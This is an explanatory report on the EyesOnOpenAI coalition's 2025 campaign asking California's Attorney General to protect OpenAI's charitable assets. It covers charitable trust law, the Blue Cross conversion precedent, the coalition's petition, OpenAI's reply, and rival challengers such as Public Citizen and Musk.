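# EyesOnOpenAI and the fight over OpenAI's charitable assets

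## The coalition, the law it relied on and the health-insurance precedent

EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of California foundations, nonprofit organizations and labor groups. Since January 2025 it has pressed the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to protect the charitable assets of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A charity may use such assets only for its stated charitable purpose. The coalition wants control of them to go to an independent charitable body that puts public benefit ahead of profit. It valued the assets at $180 billion or more in a May 2026 press release, the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). OpenAI denies ever diverting them.

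### OpenAI's structure up to December 2024

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) in December 2015, incorporating it in Delaware and running it from California. Its certificate of incorporation stated that its purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. It also declared the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose and barred any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. The coalition relied heavily on that clause in its April 2025 petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published as *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025).

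In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the board had concluded by 2018 that progress depended on computing power and that donations would never pay for enough of it. In March 2019 the board therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take in investors. Their returns were capped. The cap for the first round was 100 times the sum invested, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary.

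Staff, research and computing resources moved to the new company. OpenAI says that in return the nonprofit received a capped stake worth the fair market value of what it gave up, in addition to its claim to the leftover profits. The coalition called the cap absurdly high but conceded that the arrangement was "technically acceptable" because the charity's board stayed in charge. If the charity's control made the 2019 structure lawful, a plan to end that control was much more serious.

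OpenAI announced its new plan on December 27, 2024. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, and would issue ordinary shares. The nonprofit would swap its interest for some of those shares, at a price set by independent financial advisers. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. Investors were pushing for the change, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its recent funding depended on a new structure in the near term.

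The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* pointed out that the announcement did not state outright that the charity would lose control of the company. The coalition took it to mean that, which seems fair. In May 2025 OpenAI's board decided that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and it would hardly have needed to do so if the December plan had already left the nonprofit in control.

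### Charitable trust law and the Attorney General

California law treats a charity's property as if the charity held it in trust, even without a trust deed from a donor. By accepting money or property, a corporation with charitable articles becomes bound to use those assets for its declared purpose, an obligation called a charitable trust. The California Supreme Court held in *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953) that a charity could not legally divert its assets to anything but charitable purposes. Under a related doctrine, cy pres (roughly, "as close as possible"), the assets of a charity that changes its function or tax status must go to the use nearest the original one.

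OpenAI's stated beneficiary is humanity as a whole, which cannot sue on its own behalf, so enforcement falls mainly to the Attorney General. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964) that the Attorney General has the main responsibility for supervising charities. A state statute allows the Attorney General to investigate whether a charity is keeping to its articles, summon people to testify under oath, demand the charity's books and go to court. The coalition's campaign therefore consisted largely of letters to the Attorney General.

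OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, and under the internal affairs doctrine, the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal business, such as its bylaws and board meetings. But the coalition argued in the petition that the doctrine does not apply where another state has a closer relationship to the parties and the transaction, citing a 2012 California appeal decision, *Lidow v. Superior Court*. OpenAI had always been based in California and had built up its assets there. The supervision statute also covers any out-of-state charitable corporation doing business or holding property in California, and the nonprofit had registered to do business in the state in January 2016.

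OpenAI did not dispute the state's authority in its exchange with the coalition. Its lawyers wrote in May 2025 that the question was not worth arguing while the company was cooperating with both states. In October 2025 OpenAI signed the memorandum of understanding that settled California's review. That document, the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), describes the nonprofit as one of the out-of-state charities under the Attorney General's supervision. No court ruled on the state's authority during the review, but both sides acted as though they agreed on it.

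The other piece of law concerns what directors owe. A charity's directors have one loyalty, the charitable purpose. The directors of a Delaware PBC must balance three interests:

- the financial interests of the shareholders
- the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the public benefit named in the company's certificate

The coalition argued in its first letter to Bonta, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), that this balancing could not be squared with assets already dedicated to charity. It described the PBC as giving "equal consideration" to the public and to shareholders. The Delaware statute does not in fact require equal weights; it leaves the balance to the directors, so the public purpose could count for more than half or for a good deal less. The coalition added that only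 shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. (In the footnote to that claim the drafters left the placeholder "CITE" where the authority should have gone. By April they had found the relevant sections of the Delaware code.)

A charity can still lawfully own shares in an ordinary company. The legal dispute was therefore about whether the nonprofit would receive full value for what it gave up, and whether it could give up control of its central work at any price.

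### How the coalition came together

Bonta's office was already asking about both matters. On December 6, 2024, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI, quoting the "irrevocably dedicated" language and asking about the restructuring plan, the transfer of assets and their value. The Markup reported that he wanted a reply by January 8. The investigation may have begun as early as spring 2024, since Bonta spoke of a year and a half of work when he announced its outcome on October 28, 2025, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

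Outside pressure on Bonta also predated the coalition. Public Citizen, a national consumer group, had been writing to him for months, and in its fourth letter Public Citizen (2024) called the conversion of Blue Cross of California "perhaps the key precedent". The coalition later described itself as one of the driving forces that pushed the Attorney General to investigate. But the investigation was already under way when the coalition thanked Bonta for it in its first letter, so the coalition can only have influenced how the investigation developed.

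The coalition brought the prestige of California's charitable establishment. Its letter of January 29, 2025 (misdated 2024 on its first page) came from Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, one of the country's largest community foundations, and Orson Aguilar, head of LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that works on the Latino wealth gap. Another 25 leaders signed with them, none from a union. They came from large grantmakers such as the James Irvine Foundation, the California Community Foundation and Omidyar Network, and from advocacy groups such as the Asian Law Caucus, Public Advocates and TechEquity.

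They asked for an immediate investigation of whether OpenAI's past operations and new plan complied with nonprofit law. They also asked Bonta to go to court to stop the restructuring until someone independent had valued the charitable assets and their governance was free of profit-seeking incentives. They said a formal complaint would follow, and the April petition was that complaint.

The accompanying press release, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), put the nonprofit's assets at "as much as $157 billion". Investors had valued the whole enterprise at that amount in October 2024, and Microsoft and others had large claims on its profits. The charity's share of that value was unknown, and determining it was one of the coalition's requests.

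Labor joined in the spring, when the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, the western states council of the food and commercial workers' union and United Domestic Workers signed the April petition, along with many more community groups. The larger coalition still did not oppose for-profit business as such. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," Blackwell told the public broadcaster KQED in *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, adding that the group was not passing judgment on AI either. He wanted the assets properly accounted for and the process to end with an independent entity. That fits the January letter, which asked for a conditional halt.

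The coalition got its name later. When it and two other groups published an open letter to OpenAI on August 4, 2025, the announcement by Encode (2025), an AI policy group, referred to the "newly-named EyesOnOpenAI Coalition". Encode listed Aguilar as co-chair and the San Francisco Foundation as the associated institution. Other descriptions give more prominence to TechEquity, an Oakland nonprofit that campaigns on the tech industry's economic effects. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists TechEquity as the coalition's parent organization. According to a podcast introduction from The Verge, reposted by TechYes, TechEquity's founder, Catherine Bracy, helps run the coalition with Aguilar. These accounts are compatible if the San Francisco Foundation supported the coalition early on and TechEquity later took on more of the work of running it, though nobody involved seems to have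 publicly explained how they divided the work.

There is also no agreed count of members. The coalition has described itself as "over 50" organizations and as "more than 60", and its May 2026 press release used both figures. The signature pages explain most of the difference. The petition has 62 signature lines, but some organizations appear twice, so about 59 separate organizations signed it. Four others signed the January letter but not the petition (Catalyst California, the Latino Community Foundation, Strategic Actions for a Just Economy and the Weingart Foundation), which brings the total to about 63. So "over 50" describes the petition, and "more than 60" matches Encode's definition of the coalition as the groups that had spoken up in letters to Bonta. Both figures are based on signatures, so they don't show how many groups are active.

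### Blue Cross and Health Net

Two of the signatories, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, exist because of the precedent they cited. Both were created in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers in the state became for-profit companies and regulators required that their charitable value remain dedicated to charity. The coalition's account of this history fits in a paragraph, but the full history is more complicated and more useful for judging the comparison with OpenAI.

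Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer founded in 1937, wanted access to the capital markets. In August 1992 it proposed to move its most profitable business, the managed-care plans, into a new for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint and sell 20 percent of the shares to the public. The parent would stay nonprofit and keep the rest of the stock and nearly all the votes. According to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, it did not convert outright partly because the national Blue Cross association did not let a for-profit company be the main holder of the brand. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, approved the deal in January 1993 without asking for a charitable payment. The share sale raised $517 million.

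Consumers Union and the California Medical Association objected that Blue Cross had found a loophole. California expected a nonprofit that converted to hand its value to charity, but Blue Cross had not converted, only its subsidiary had, and no statute covered that case. Legislators threatened a bill, and in the summer of 1993 Blue Cross settled with them for $100 million. (Accounts differ on whether this was a lump sum or $5 million a year for 20 years.)

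A new commissioner of corporations, Gary Mendoza, took office that August and reopened the matter. In April 1994 he told Blue Cross to spend at least $100 million on charity that year and to give at least 40 percent of its WellPoint shares to a new foundation. Blue Cross replied that he had no statutory basis for demanding the stock, and in May he threatened enforcement action. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Blue Cross Says It Will Donate $100 Million* (1994) that by the end of that month the insurer was offering $100 million for the year and 22.5 percent of its stake, while the state maintained that Blue Cross owed Californians the value of all its assets, including all of its WellPoint stock.

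In May 1994 the national association began admitting for-profit licensees, and in September Blue Cross proposed to convert completely and give all its remaining assets to two new foundations. Blue Cross wanted to base the price on WellPoint's share price, but Mendoza's department wanted to test the market by putting the company up for sale. A rival insurer, Blue Shield, bid as much as $4.8 billion. WellPoint turned that down and agreed to merge with another company. Mendoza approved the merger in September 1995, with $1 billion in cash and about $2.3 billion in shares going to the foundations. He had already objected that the foundations would be too close to WellPoint, and he made changes to their board a condition of approval. Three months later the merger fell apart over which executives would run the combined company. Mendoza said at the time that Blue Cross still owed the money, according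 to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants’ Deal Off*.

It paid in May 1996, under a plan that both companies called a recapitalization. Two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received roughly 80 percent of WellPoint's stock plus cash, about $3 billion in all, and had to bring their voting share below 5 percent within five years. Consumer Reports, whose publisher, Consumers Union, had been a party to the fight, says the regulator hired independent consultants to advise on the valuation and on how to govern the foundations. Even so, "full value" depended partly on how it was calculated. Four fifths of Blue Shield's rejected bid would have come to about $3.8 billion.

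In a simpler case, Health Net endowed the California Wellness Foundation with $300 million and 80 percent of its stock when it went for-profit in 1992. The shares were nonvoting, so the foundation had no control over the company. In 1996 the legislature followed up with a law that required public input, an independent valuation and the Attorney General's written consent for health-care conversions.

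In its petition, the coalition slanted this history by crediting "the Attorney General" with securing the billions. The histories and news reports from the time credit Mendoza, a commissioner with licensing power over health plans. They mention Dan Lungren, then the Attorney General, mainly as someone a legislator asked to sue.

### OpenAI's objection, and what is left of the analogy

OpenAI dismissed the comparison in a footnote to its reply of May 15, 2025. It wrote that cases about nonprofits that had converted were irrelevant because its own nonprofit was not converting. It added that the 1990s actions were based on section 5914 of the Corporations Code, which applies to nonprofits that operate or control a health facility.

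The statutory half of this argument is right about OpenAI but doubtful about the history. Section 5914 clearly does not cover an AI company, and the coalition itself had described the 1996 law as a health-sector law. But that law came after the fight over Blue Cross. Mendoza made his demands in 1993 and 1994, when Blue Cross was complaining that no statute supported them.

The other half of the objection is close to what Blue Cross argued. It too maintained that the charity had not converted because only part of its business had moved, as the Corporate Research Project's *Anthem (formerly WellPoint)* recounts, and it too kept control of the subsidiary. The state still made demands of it, even though a regulator had first approved the move. Missouri regulators also allowed a Blue Cross plan to move about 80 percent of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, then changed their minds. The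 insurer sued them and lost, and a settlement created a health foundation with stock worth about $400 million by the time Governing surveyed such conversions in *Stinging the Blues*.

Yet Blue Cross handed over everything only after it had chosen to convert completely. Before then, Mendoza had asked for 40 percent of its stake. The analogy is therefore a strong argument against OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have made the charity a shareholder without control. It is a weaker argument against the May 2025 plan, which left the charity in control and which OpenAI was defending when it wrote the footnote.

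It also has little legal force. WellPoint decided against a court challenge that might have taken years, so no California judge ever ruled on whether Mendoza was entitled to what he got. Governing magazine attributed much of his success to blunders by the company, which had offended both a leading legislator and the governor. The sums varied enormously in other states. Nevada's regulators failed to value their Blue Cross plan before its assets left the state, and ended up with $1.5 million.

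The health-plan cases also differ from OpenAI's in the charity's purpose. A foundation that pays for clinics is a reasonable substitute for a charity that insured the sick. But OpenAI's charity exists to see that a particular technology benefits everyone, and a foundation with a large endowment and no say over that technology might be a poor replacement, however generous the valuation. Those cases offer a good deal of guidance on how to price a charity's assets and keep the recipient independent, but very little on what to do when control of the business is part of the charitable purpose.

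## The April 2025 petition and OpenAI's answer

The coalition filed its petition with Bonta on April 9, 2025, when OpenAI still intended to carry out its December plan. Bonta was already investigating, which the petitioners applauded, but they now wanted him to sue. According to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), the petition was a formal step that would oblige his office to respond.

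The San Francisco Foundation's 29-page *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) rests on the principle that a charity may do its work through a for-profit company as long as it really controls that company. The coalition argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had control on paper in 2019, lost it in practice in 2023 and was about to give it up altogether.

### From the 2019 transfer to the December plan

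By 2019 the nonprofit had a team of leading researchers and the technology they had built, including GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It had also taken in almost $50 million in donations and grants in 2018 alone. The coalition counted all of this as charitable assets. Most of it moved to the for-profit subsidiary, and the coalition argued that this transfer "only avoided clear impermissibility" because the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. It cited two federal tax cases, *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999) and *St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003), about charities that had gone into business with for-profit health companies. In both, the charity's tax exemption depended on whether it had kept control of the joint business.

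The coalition then turned to November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because he was "not consistently candid" with it. The directors were reportedly concerned that Altman had misled them about safety processes and had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments. (The coalition also wrote that the directors learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, but the article it cites is about the launch of ChatGPT.) Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The coalition concluded that the board had control only when that control did not conflict with profit.

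That is the most important step in the argument and the hardest to prove. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it. It backed down because employees were ready to leave, and a charity that depends so heavily on its staff may be unable to resist that threat, however good its legal rights are. The episode is strong evidence that legal control was not enough, but weaker evidence that anyone had broken the law.

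Another alleged breach concerned the nonprofit's stated purpose. In its 2015 certificate, the nonprofit committed to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", that is, to publish its technology for anyone to use. In 2020 it changed its purpose to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It also replaced the commitment to open source its technology with one to "distribute" it.

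The coalition admitted there were serious arguments against open-source AI. But the change came soon after OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft began, and it let Microsoft sell exclusive access to OpenAI's technology. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeal court had ruled that a charity that had long run a hospital could not spend its assets on clinics, however desirable the clinics were. The coalition argued that, by the same reasoning, donations from before 2020 and the products built with them had to serve the original purpose. The original commitment was loose, though, because OpenAI had promised only to "seek" to open-source its technology "when applicable".

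The coalition saw the December plan as an open breach of charitable trust, because the new PBC would run the whole business. It argued that a PBC's directors may act for the public good, but nobody can make them do so on the public's behalf. Under the Delaware statute, they owe the public no duty, and only substantial shareholders can sue, so the Attorney General could not intervene.

Finally, the coalition argued that OpenAI was breaking federal tax law, which does not allow a tax-exempt charity's earnings to enrich private parties. Not all the terms of OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft were public, so the coalition relied on press reports and commentary. It wrote that Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49 percent up to an apparent cap of $92 billion. The nonprofit would get nothing until the second period, when it would get 2 percent.

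### The demands and the price of control

The coalition asked Bonta for a "robust investigation", with discovery and forensic accounting, to establish what the assets were, whether the conversion was legal and how far private parties had benefited. It also asked him to file a lawsuit to secure:

- an injunction against the restructuring until OpenAI had fully dealt with all concerns about charitable assets, control and purpose
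- a full accounting of all assets received, disbursed, invested and developed
- a valuation at full market value that included the nonprofit's existing right to control OpenAI's direction and operations
- a valuation of at least $97.4 billion
- the distribution of all charitable assets to new or existing charities fully independent of OpenAI, with strong independent boards and the skills and track record to pursue the charitable purposes

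The right to control a company is worth money even without a share of its profits. Whoever holds it decides who runs the company, whether to sell it and what to do with its earnings, so buyers of ordinary companies usually pay more per share for a controlling block. At OpenAI this right was unusually strong. In a letter to Bonta the following month, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers noted that the company had told investors it might reinvest all its cash and never make a profit. The nonprofit's board could therefore decide, in principle, whether investors ever got a return. Investors stood to gain a great deal if the nonprofit gave up that power, even if its share of the profits stayed the same, and a valuation based only on the profit share would leave this out.

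The figure of $97.4 billion came from a bid that Elon Musk and other investors had made for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The bid was an imperfect floor for the assets' value. Altman had rejected it immediately, and Musk owned a competing AI company, so the price may have reflected what OpenAI was worth to a rival, or a wish to make the restructuring more expensive. Still, it was a public offer, and it came to about a third of the $300 billion at which investors valued the whole company that spring. Such a price is hard to explain without putting a high value on control, on the distant profits above the investors' caps, or on both.

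The coalition used the $300 billion figure carelessly in its publicity. In its press release, the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, it asked Bonta to protect "up to $300 billion" in charitable assets, and a few lines later Blackwell put the figure at "over $300 billion". But that was the market value OpenAI had reported for the entire company, as Fortune (2025) noted. It included the stakes of Microsoft, other investors and employees, along with $40 billion that SoftBank and others were to invest. In the petition, the coalition correctly used the number as a valuation of the whole company. Investors had contributed many billions of their own by then, although one could argue that everything OpenAI had built grew out of charitable assets.

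The press release was also milder than the petition. In it, the coalition called for a halt to the conversion until Bonta had calculated the value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits, which implies that the conversion could then go ahead. That fits Blackwell's position that the coalition did not oppose conversions in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that ending the nonprofit's control would in itself be a breach of trust. Perhaps the coalition would have accepted full payment as second best.

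*Queen of Angels* also limited what the coalition could ask for. If a hospital charity's money could not go to clinics, money recovered from OpenAI could not go to just any good cause in California. The petitioners respected that limit in their formal demands, which tied the money to OpenAI's charitable purposes, but the press release described the recipients more broadly, as nonprofits "committed to serving the public interest".

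### OpenAI keeps nonprofit control

On May 5, less than four weeks after the filing, OpenAI dropped the most contested part of its plan. The subsidiary would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, but the nonprofit would control it as well as own a large stake. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2025), board chair Bret Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders," whom he did not name, and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

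In an accompanying letter to employees, Altman explained why the rest of the plan remained. He wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services available to everyone, and might eventually need trillions. The capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant AGI effort, he said, but not in a world with many. OpenAI would therefore have "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". It would remove the caps on investors' returns, and the nonprofit would lose its claim to everything above them. In exchange, the nonprofit would get shares, in an amount that independent financial advisers would support.

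Both attorneys general left the matter open. Bonta's office called it "an ongoing matter", Fortune reported. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in a statement that she would review whether the nonprofit "retains appropriate control", Axios reported in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

The coalition responded coolly. In statements gathered in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, Blackwell said he was glad that OpenAI was responding to questions about the restructuring, but that it had not dealt with the fundamental problem of "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit". He called on OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent public trust with no ties to for-profit interests, and the coalition again asked Bonta to investigate. Although the petitioners had complained about the loss of control, they thought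 that control by the existing board protected very little. That board had been formed after the failed dismissal of Altman, who sat on it, and the petitioners had already written that investors had replaced its mission-minded members with corporate insiders.

The coalition met Bonta in May and sent him an urgent letter in June, asking him to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit structure, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. The coalition pointed to OpenAI's renegotiations with Microsoft and other investors as proof that it put profit first. It also complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little for the public to judge whether it was pursuing its mission.

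According to the magazine, the coalition now wanted OpenAI to hand over only the nonprofit's assets that were unrelated to its commercial operations, whereas the petition had sought all of them. The coalition also wanted the new charity's board to be selected through a transparent process and to have the power to monitor OpenAI's business and enforce oversight. That power would fix a weakness in the petition, under which the independent charities might have ended up with a lot of money but no say over the technology. But it is unclear which assets the coalition meant, since OpenAI maintained that the nonprofit's main assets were its stakes in the commercial business.

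### OpenAI's reply of May 15

OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, answered the petition ten days after OpenAI's May 5 announcement. They wrote that it was "just not true" that the nonprofit was contemplating a conversion or would lose control of OpenAI's core work. They said the nonprofit alone could appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. These commitments were firmer than those in the announcement, where OpenAI had promised control without defining it.

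This answer to the petition was a little unfair, though. The coalition had described the plan as it stood in April, and the lawyers themselves wrote that the board had decided "this month" to keep control. The lawyers were strictly right about the word "conversion", since the nonprofit would have remained a charity even under the December plan.

They also disputed what the charitable assets were. Without conceding that a charitable trust existed, they argued that the assets consisted "principally" of equity in the for-profit subsidiary, and that there was no breach because nobody had diverted that equity to private ends. On this view, the charitable obligation applies to the shares the nonprofit received in 2019 and no longer to the technology it exchanged for them. OpenAI did not list the nonprofit's right of control among the assets, although that was the asset whose value the coalition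 most wanted counted.

A good deal then depended on the terms of the 2019 exchange. The lawyers based their claim of fair market value on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had requested. If the price was fair, OpenAI's case is unlike *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), one of the coalition's precedents, in which a charity had allegedly given assets to its own members for nothing. But the lawyers gave no figure and did not name the valuer. Bonta could demand to see the valuation, while the coalition had to take it on trust. A fair price in 2019 would also not settle whether the nonprofit did well out of the later deals that, according to the coalition, diluted its share. On those the lawyers said only that OpenAI had negotiated with Microsoft at arm's length. (The coalition had also complained that OpenAI should have reported the 2019 transfer to the Attorney General. The lawyers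 replied that it had, citing an annual filing from November 2020, twenty months after the event.)

OpenAI's lawyers stressed that virtually all of its employees had supported Altman in November 2023, and called it outrageous to suggest that they were motivated "solely" by money. The coalition had written that staff and investors had "enormous financial stakes", not that money was their only motive. The lawyers added that the nonprofit had since appointed five new independent directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Those reforms may well have improved the board's supervision, but they would not necessarily help it to dismiss a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep, whatever the staff's motives.

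OpenAI's lawyers answered the tax argument by pointing to the Mozilla Foundation, a charity that promotes an open internet. It controls the for-profit Mozilla Corporation, which develops the Firefox browser and has made deals with Google and Yahoo. Mozilla is a good example of a charity lawfully working through a business, but the foundation owns all of the corporation, so there are no outside shareholders to enrich. The coalition's objection was to OpenAI's outside investors. OpenAI had a better reply in a footnote, which was that the coalition had taken its tax argument to the wrong official. Bonta's office had written in April, when it turned down Musk's request to sue in the state's name, that questions of tax-exempt status were for the Internal Revenue Service.

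The lawyers concluded that the remedies the coalition sought were unfounded because its claims were. They argued that the coalition wanted to stop a restructuring that nobody was planning, and to use a "sham bid" to price a change of control that would not happen.

### Which claims the May decision overtook

The decision did dispose of the claim that OpenAI was about to end nonprofit control altogether. It also made the request to halt that plan moot and removed most of the case for a $97.4 billion floor, since the nonprofit was no longer selling what Musk had offered to buy.

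Part of the argument about control still applied, in a weaker form. OpenAI had told investors in the old subsidiary that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The PBC's directors would instead be legally required to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, although the nonprofit could dismiss them if it disliked the result. The nonprofit was therefore still giving up the mission's priority over profit, and the coalition could still ask what that priority was worth.

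A valuation was also still necessary, because the nonprofit was going to exchange its capped stake and its claim to the leftover profits for shares in the PBC, and someone had to decide how many shares it should get. The May decision did not affect the coalition's complaints about the price in 2019, the later dilution and the board's defeat in 2023, or its claim that the nonprofit had diverted assets by dropping its open-source commitment. OpenAI's lawyers did not answer that last claim or mention *Queen of Angels*.

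## Other challengers, and OpenAI's dealings with its critics

Several other opponents of the restructuring were also asking Bonta to act. One group wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep its power over the technology, and another wanted the nonprofit dissolved. Meta, a commercial rival, wrote to Bonta in December 2024 urging him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. According to The Markup (2025), Meta argued that startups would otherwise learn to use a charity's tax status until they began making money. Elon Musk, another commercial rival, was suing OpenAI and had offered to buy the nonprofit's assets.

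### Keeping control or selling it

Public Citizen had been asking Bonta to investigate OpenAI since January 2024. By late that year, it was calling for the nonprofit to be dissolved. Its letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, also called for the company to pay a new, independent charity "well north of $30 billion".

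Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit could not bargain honestly with its own subsidiary. Altman would represent both sides, and the directors who took over after his failed dismissal had, in its view, been chosen to serve the business. It said an outside adjudicator would not help if the same two parties paid for one. Public Citizen also expected the company to pay in shares because it was short of cash. At the valuation of the time, $30 billion in shares came to about 20 percent of the company. That would probably have made the nonprofit its largest shareholder, and Public Citizen did not trust the nonprofit with that power.

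In April 2025, Not for Private Gain (2025) made the opposite demand. This open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked the same two attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge. The signatories argued that "no amount of money" would serve the charity's purpose better than control over one of the world's leading AI companies. They saw building AGI as only one way to pursue that purpose.

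The signatories listed the protections that the December 2024 plan put at risk. These included the mission's priority over profit, the caps on investors' returns, and the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft's contract gave it no right to AGI. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. Altman had cited most of these protections in his May 2023 testimony to Congress, and the signatories asked why OpenAI regarded them as obstacles a year later.

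Ten former employees and three Nobel laureates supported the letter, according to *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*, a news report reposted by Value the Markets. OpenAI responded that any changes would help the broader public benefit from AI. It added that its for-profit would be a PBC, like Anthropic and Musk's xAI, but that OpenAI would also have a nonprofit arm.

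The two remedies are hard to combine. The payment Public Citizen wanted was largely the price of control, so if the nonprofit kept control, most of the reason for the payment would disappear. But keeping control would leave the technology under a board that Public Citizen considered unfit. The coalition agreed with part of each position. It argued in the petition that ending the nonprofit's control would breach the charitable trust, and it also wanted the assets transferred to an independent nonprofit. An independent charity that took over both the control and the money might have satisfied all three groups, but the state would have had to put new people in charge of one of the world's most valuable private companies.

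OpenAI's May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control gave Not for Private Gain much of what it had asked for, at least on paper. Its lead authors and the coalition both wanted to know what "control" would mean. On August 4 they and The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, published an open letter to OpenAI. By Encode's count, the letter had more than 100 signatories at its release, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart and Helen Toner, one of the directors who left OpenAI's board after Altman's dismissal.

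The organizers asked seven questions in the letter, including whether OpenAI would still have a legal duty to put its mission first, whether the nonprofit would lose power, and whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts of interest. The other questions concerned the profit caps, the commercial use of AGI, OpenAI's commitment to its charter, and the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its subsidiary. The list of signatories was probably broad partly because people who disagreed about the remedy could all sign a request for information. OpenAI does not seem to have answered publicly.

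### Musk's lawsuit

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He first sued in early 2024, accusing Altman of betraying OpenAI's founding aims, and brought a federal case that summer. Other critics soon used his allegations, and Public Citizen forwarded some of them to Bonta in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*.

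In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while Musk's federal case was pending. She offered an early trial because of "the public interest at stake", Fortune (2025) reported. She considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She found Musk's emails with OpenAI's other founders "highly suggestive" but not enough. Other evidence suggested that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself.

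The ruling was less discouraging for the coalition than it sounds, because the coalition relied on the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, while Musk was trying to prove a trust largely from what the founders had told him.

Musk also wanted to sue in the name of the state. California allows a private person, called a relator, to do this if the Attorney General agrees. Musk applied with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, and Bonta's office turned them down on April 14, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). That was five days after the coalition filed its petition.

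Bonta's office told Musk that he had not shown how his action would benefit the public. Its letter, quoted in MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), added that he apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use", whereas a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. Two months earlier, Musk and other investors had bid $97.4 billion for those assets. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. In June the office declined to reconsider because no statute provided for reconsideration, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

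These objections were about Musk, and they did not apply to the coalition in the same way. It had asked Bonta to bring the case himself, and none of its members had tried to buy OpenAI. (The petition did allow existing charities to receive the assets, so a skeptic could say that some of the signatories had an interest too, though a much more remote one.)

Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Musk's lawyer nevertheless cited the "coalition of labor and charitable organizations" as one of the groups that had joined Musk in urging a stop to the plan. The coalition had used Musk's bid as a minimum valuation in its petition, but it did not join his lawsuit, and a sale to him would have transferred the assets to a competitor.

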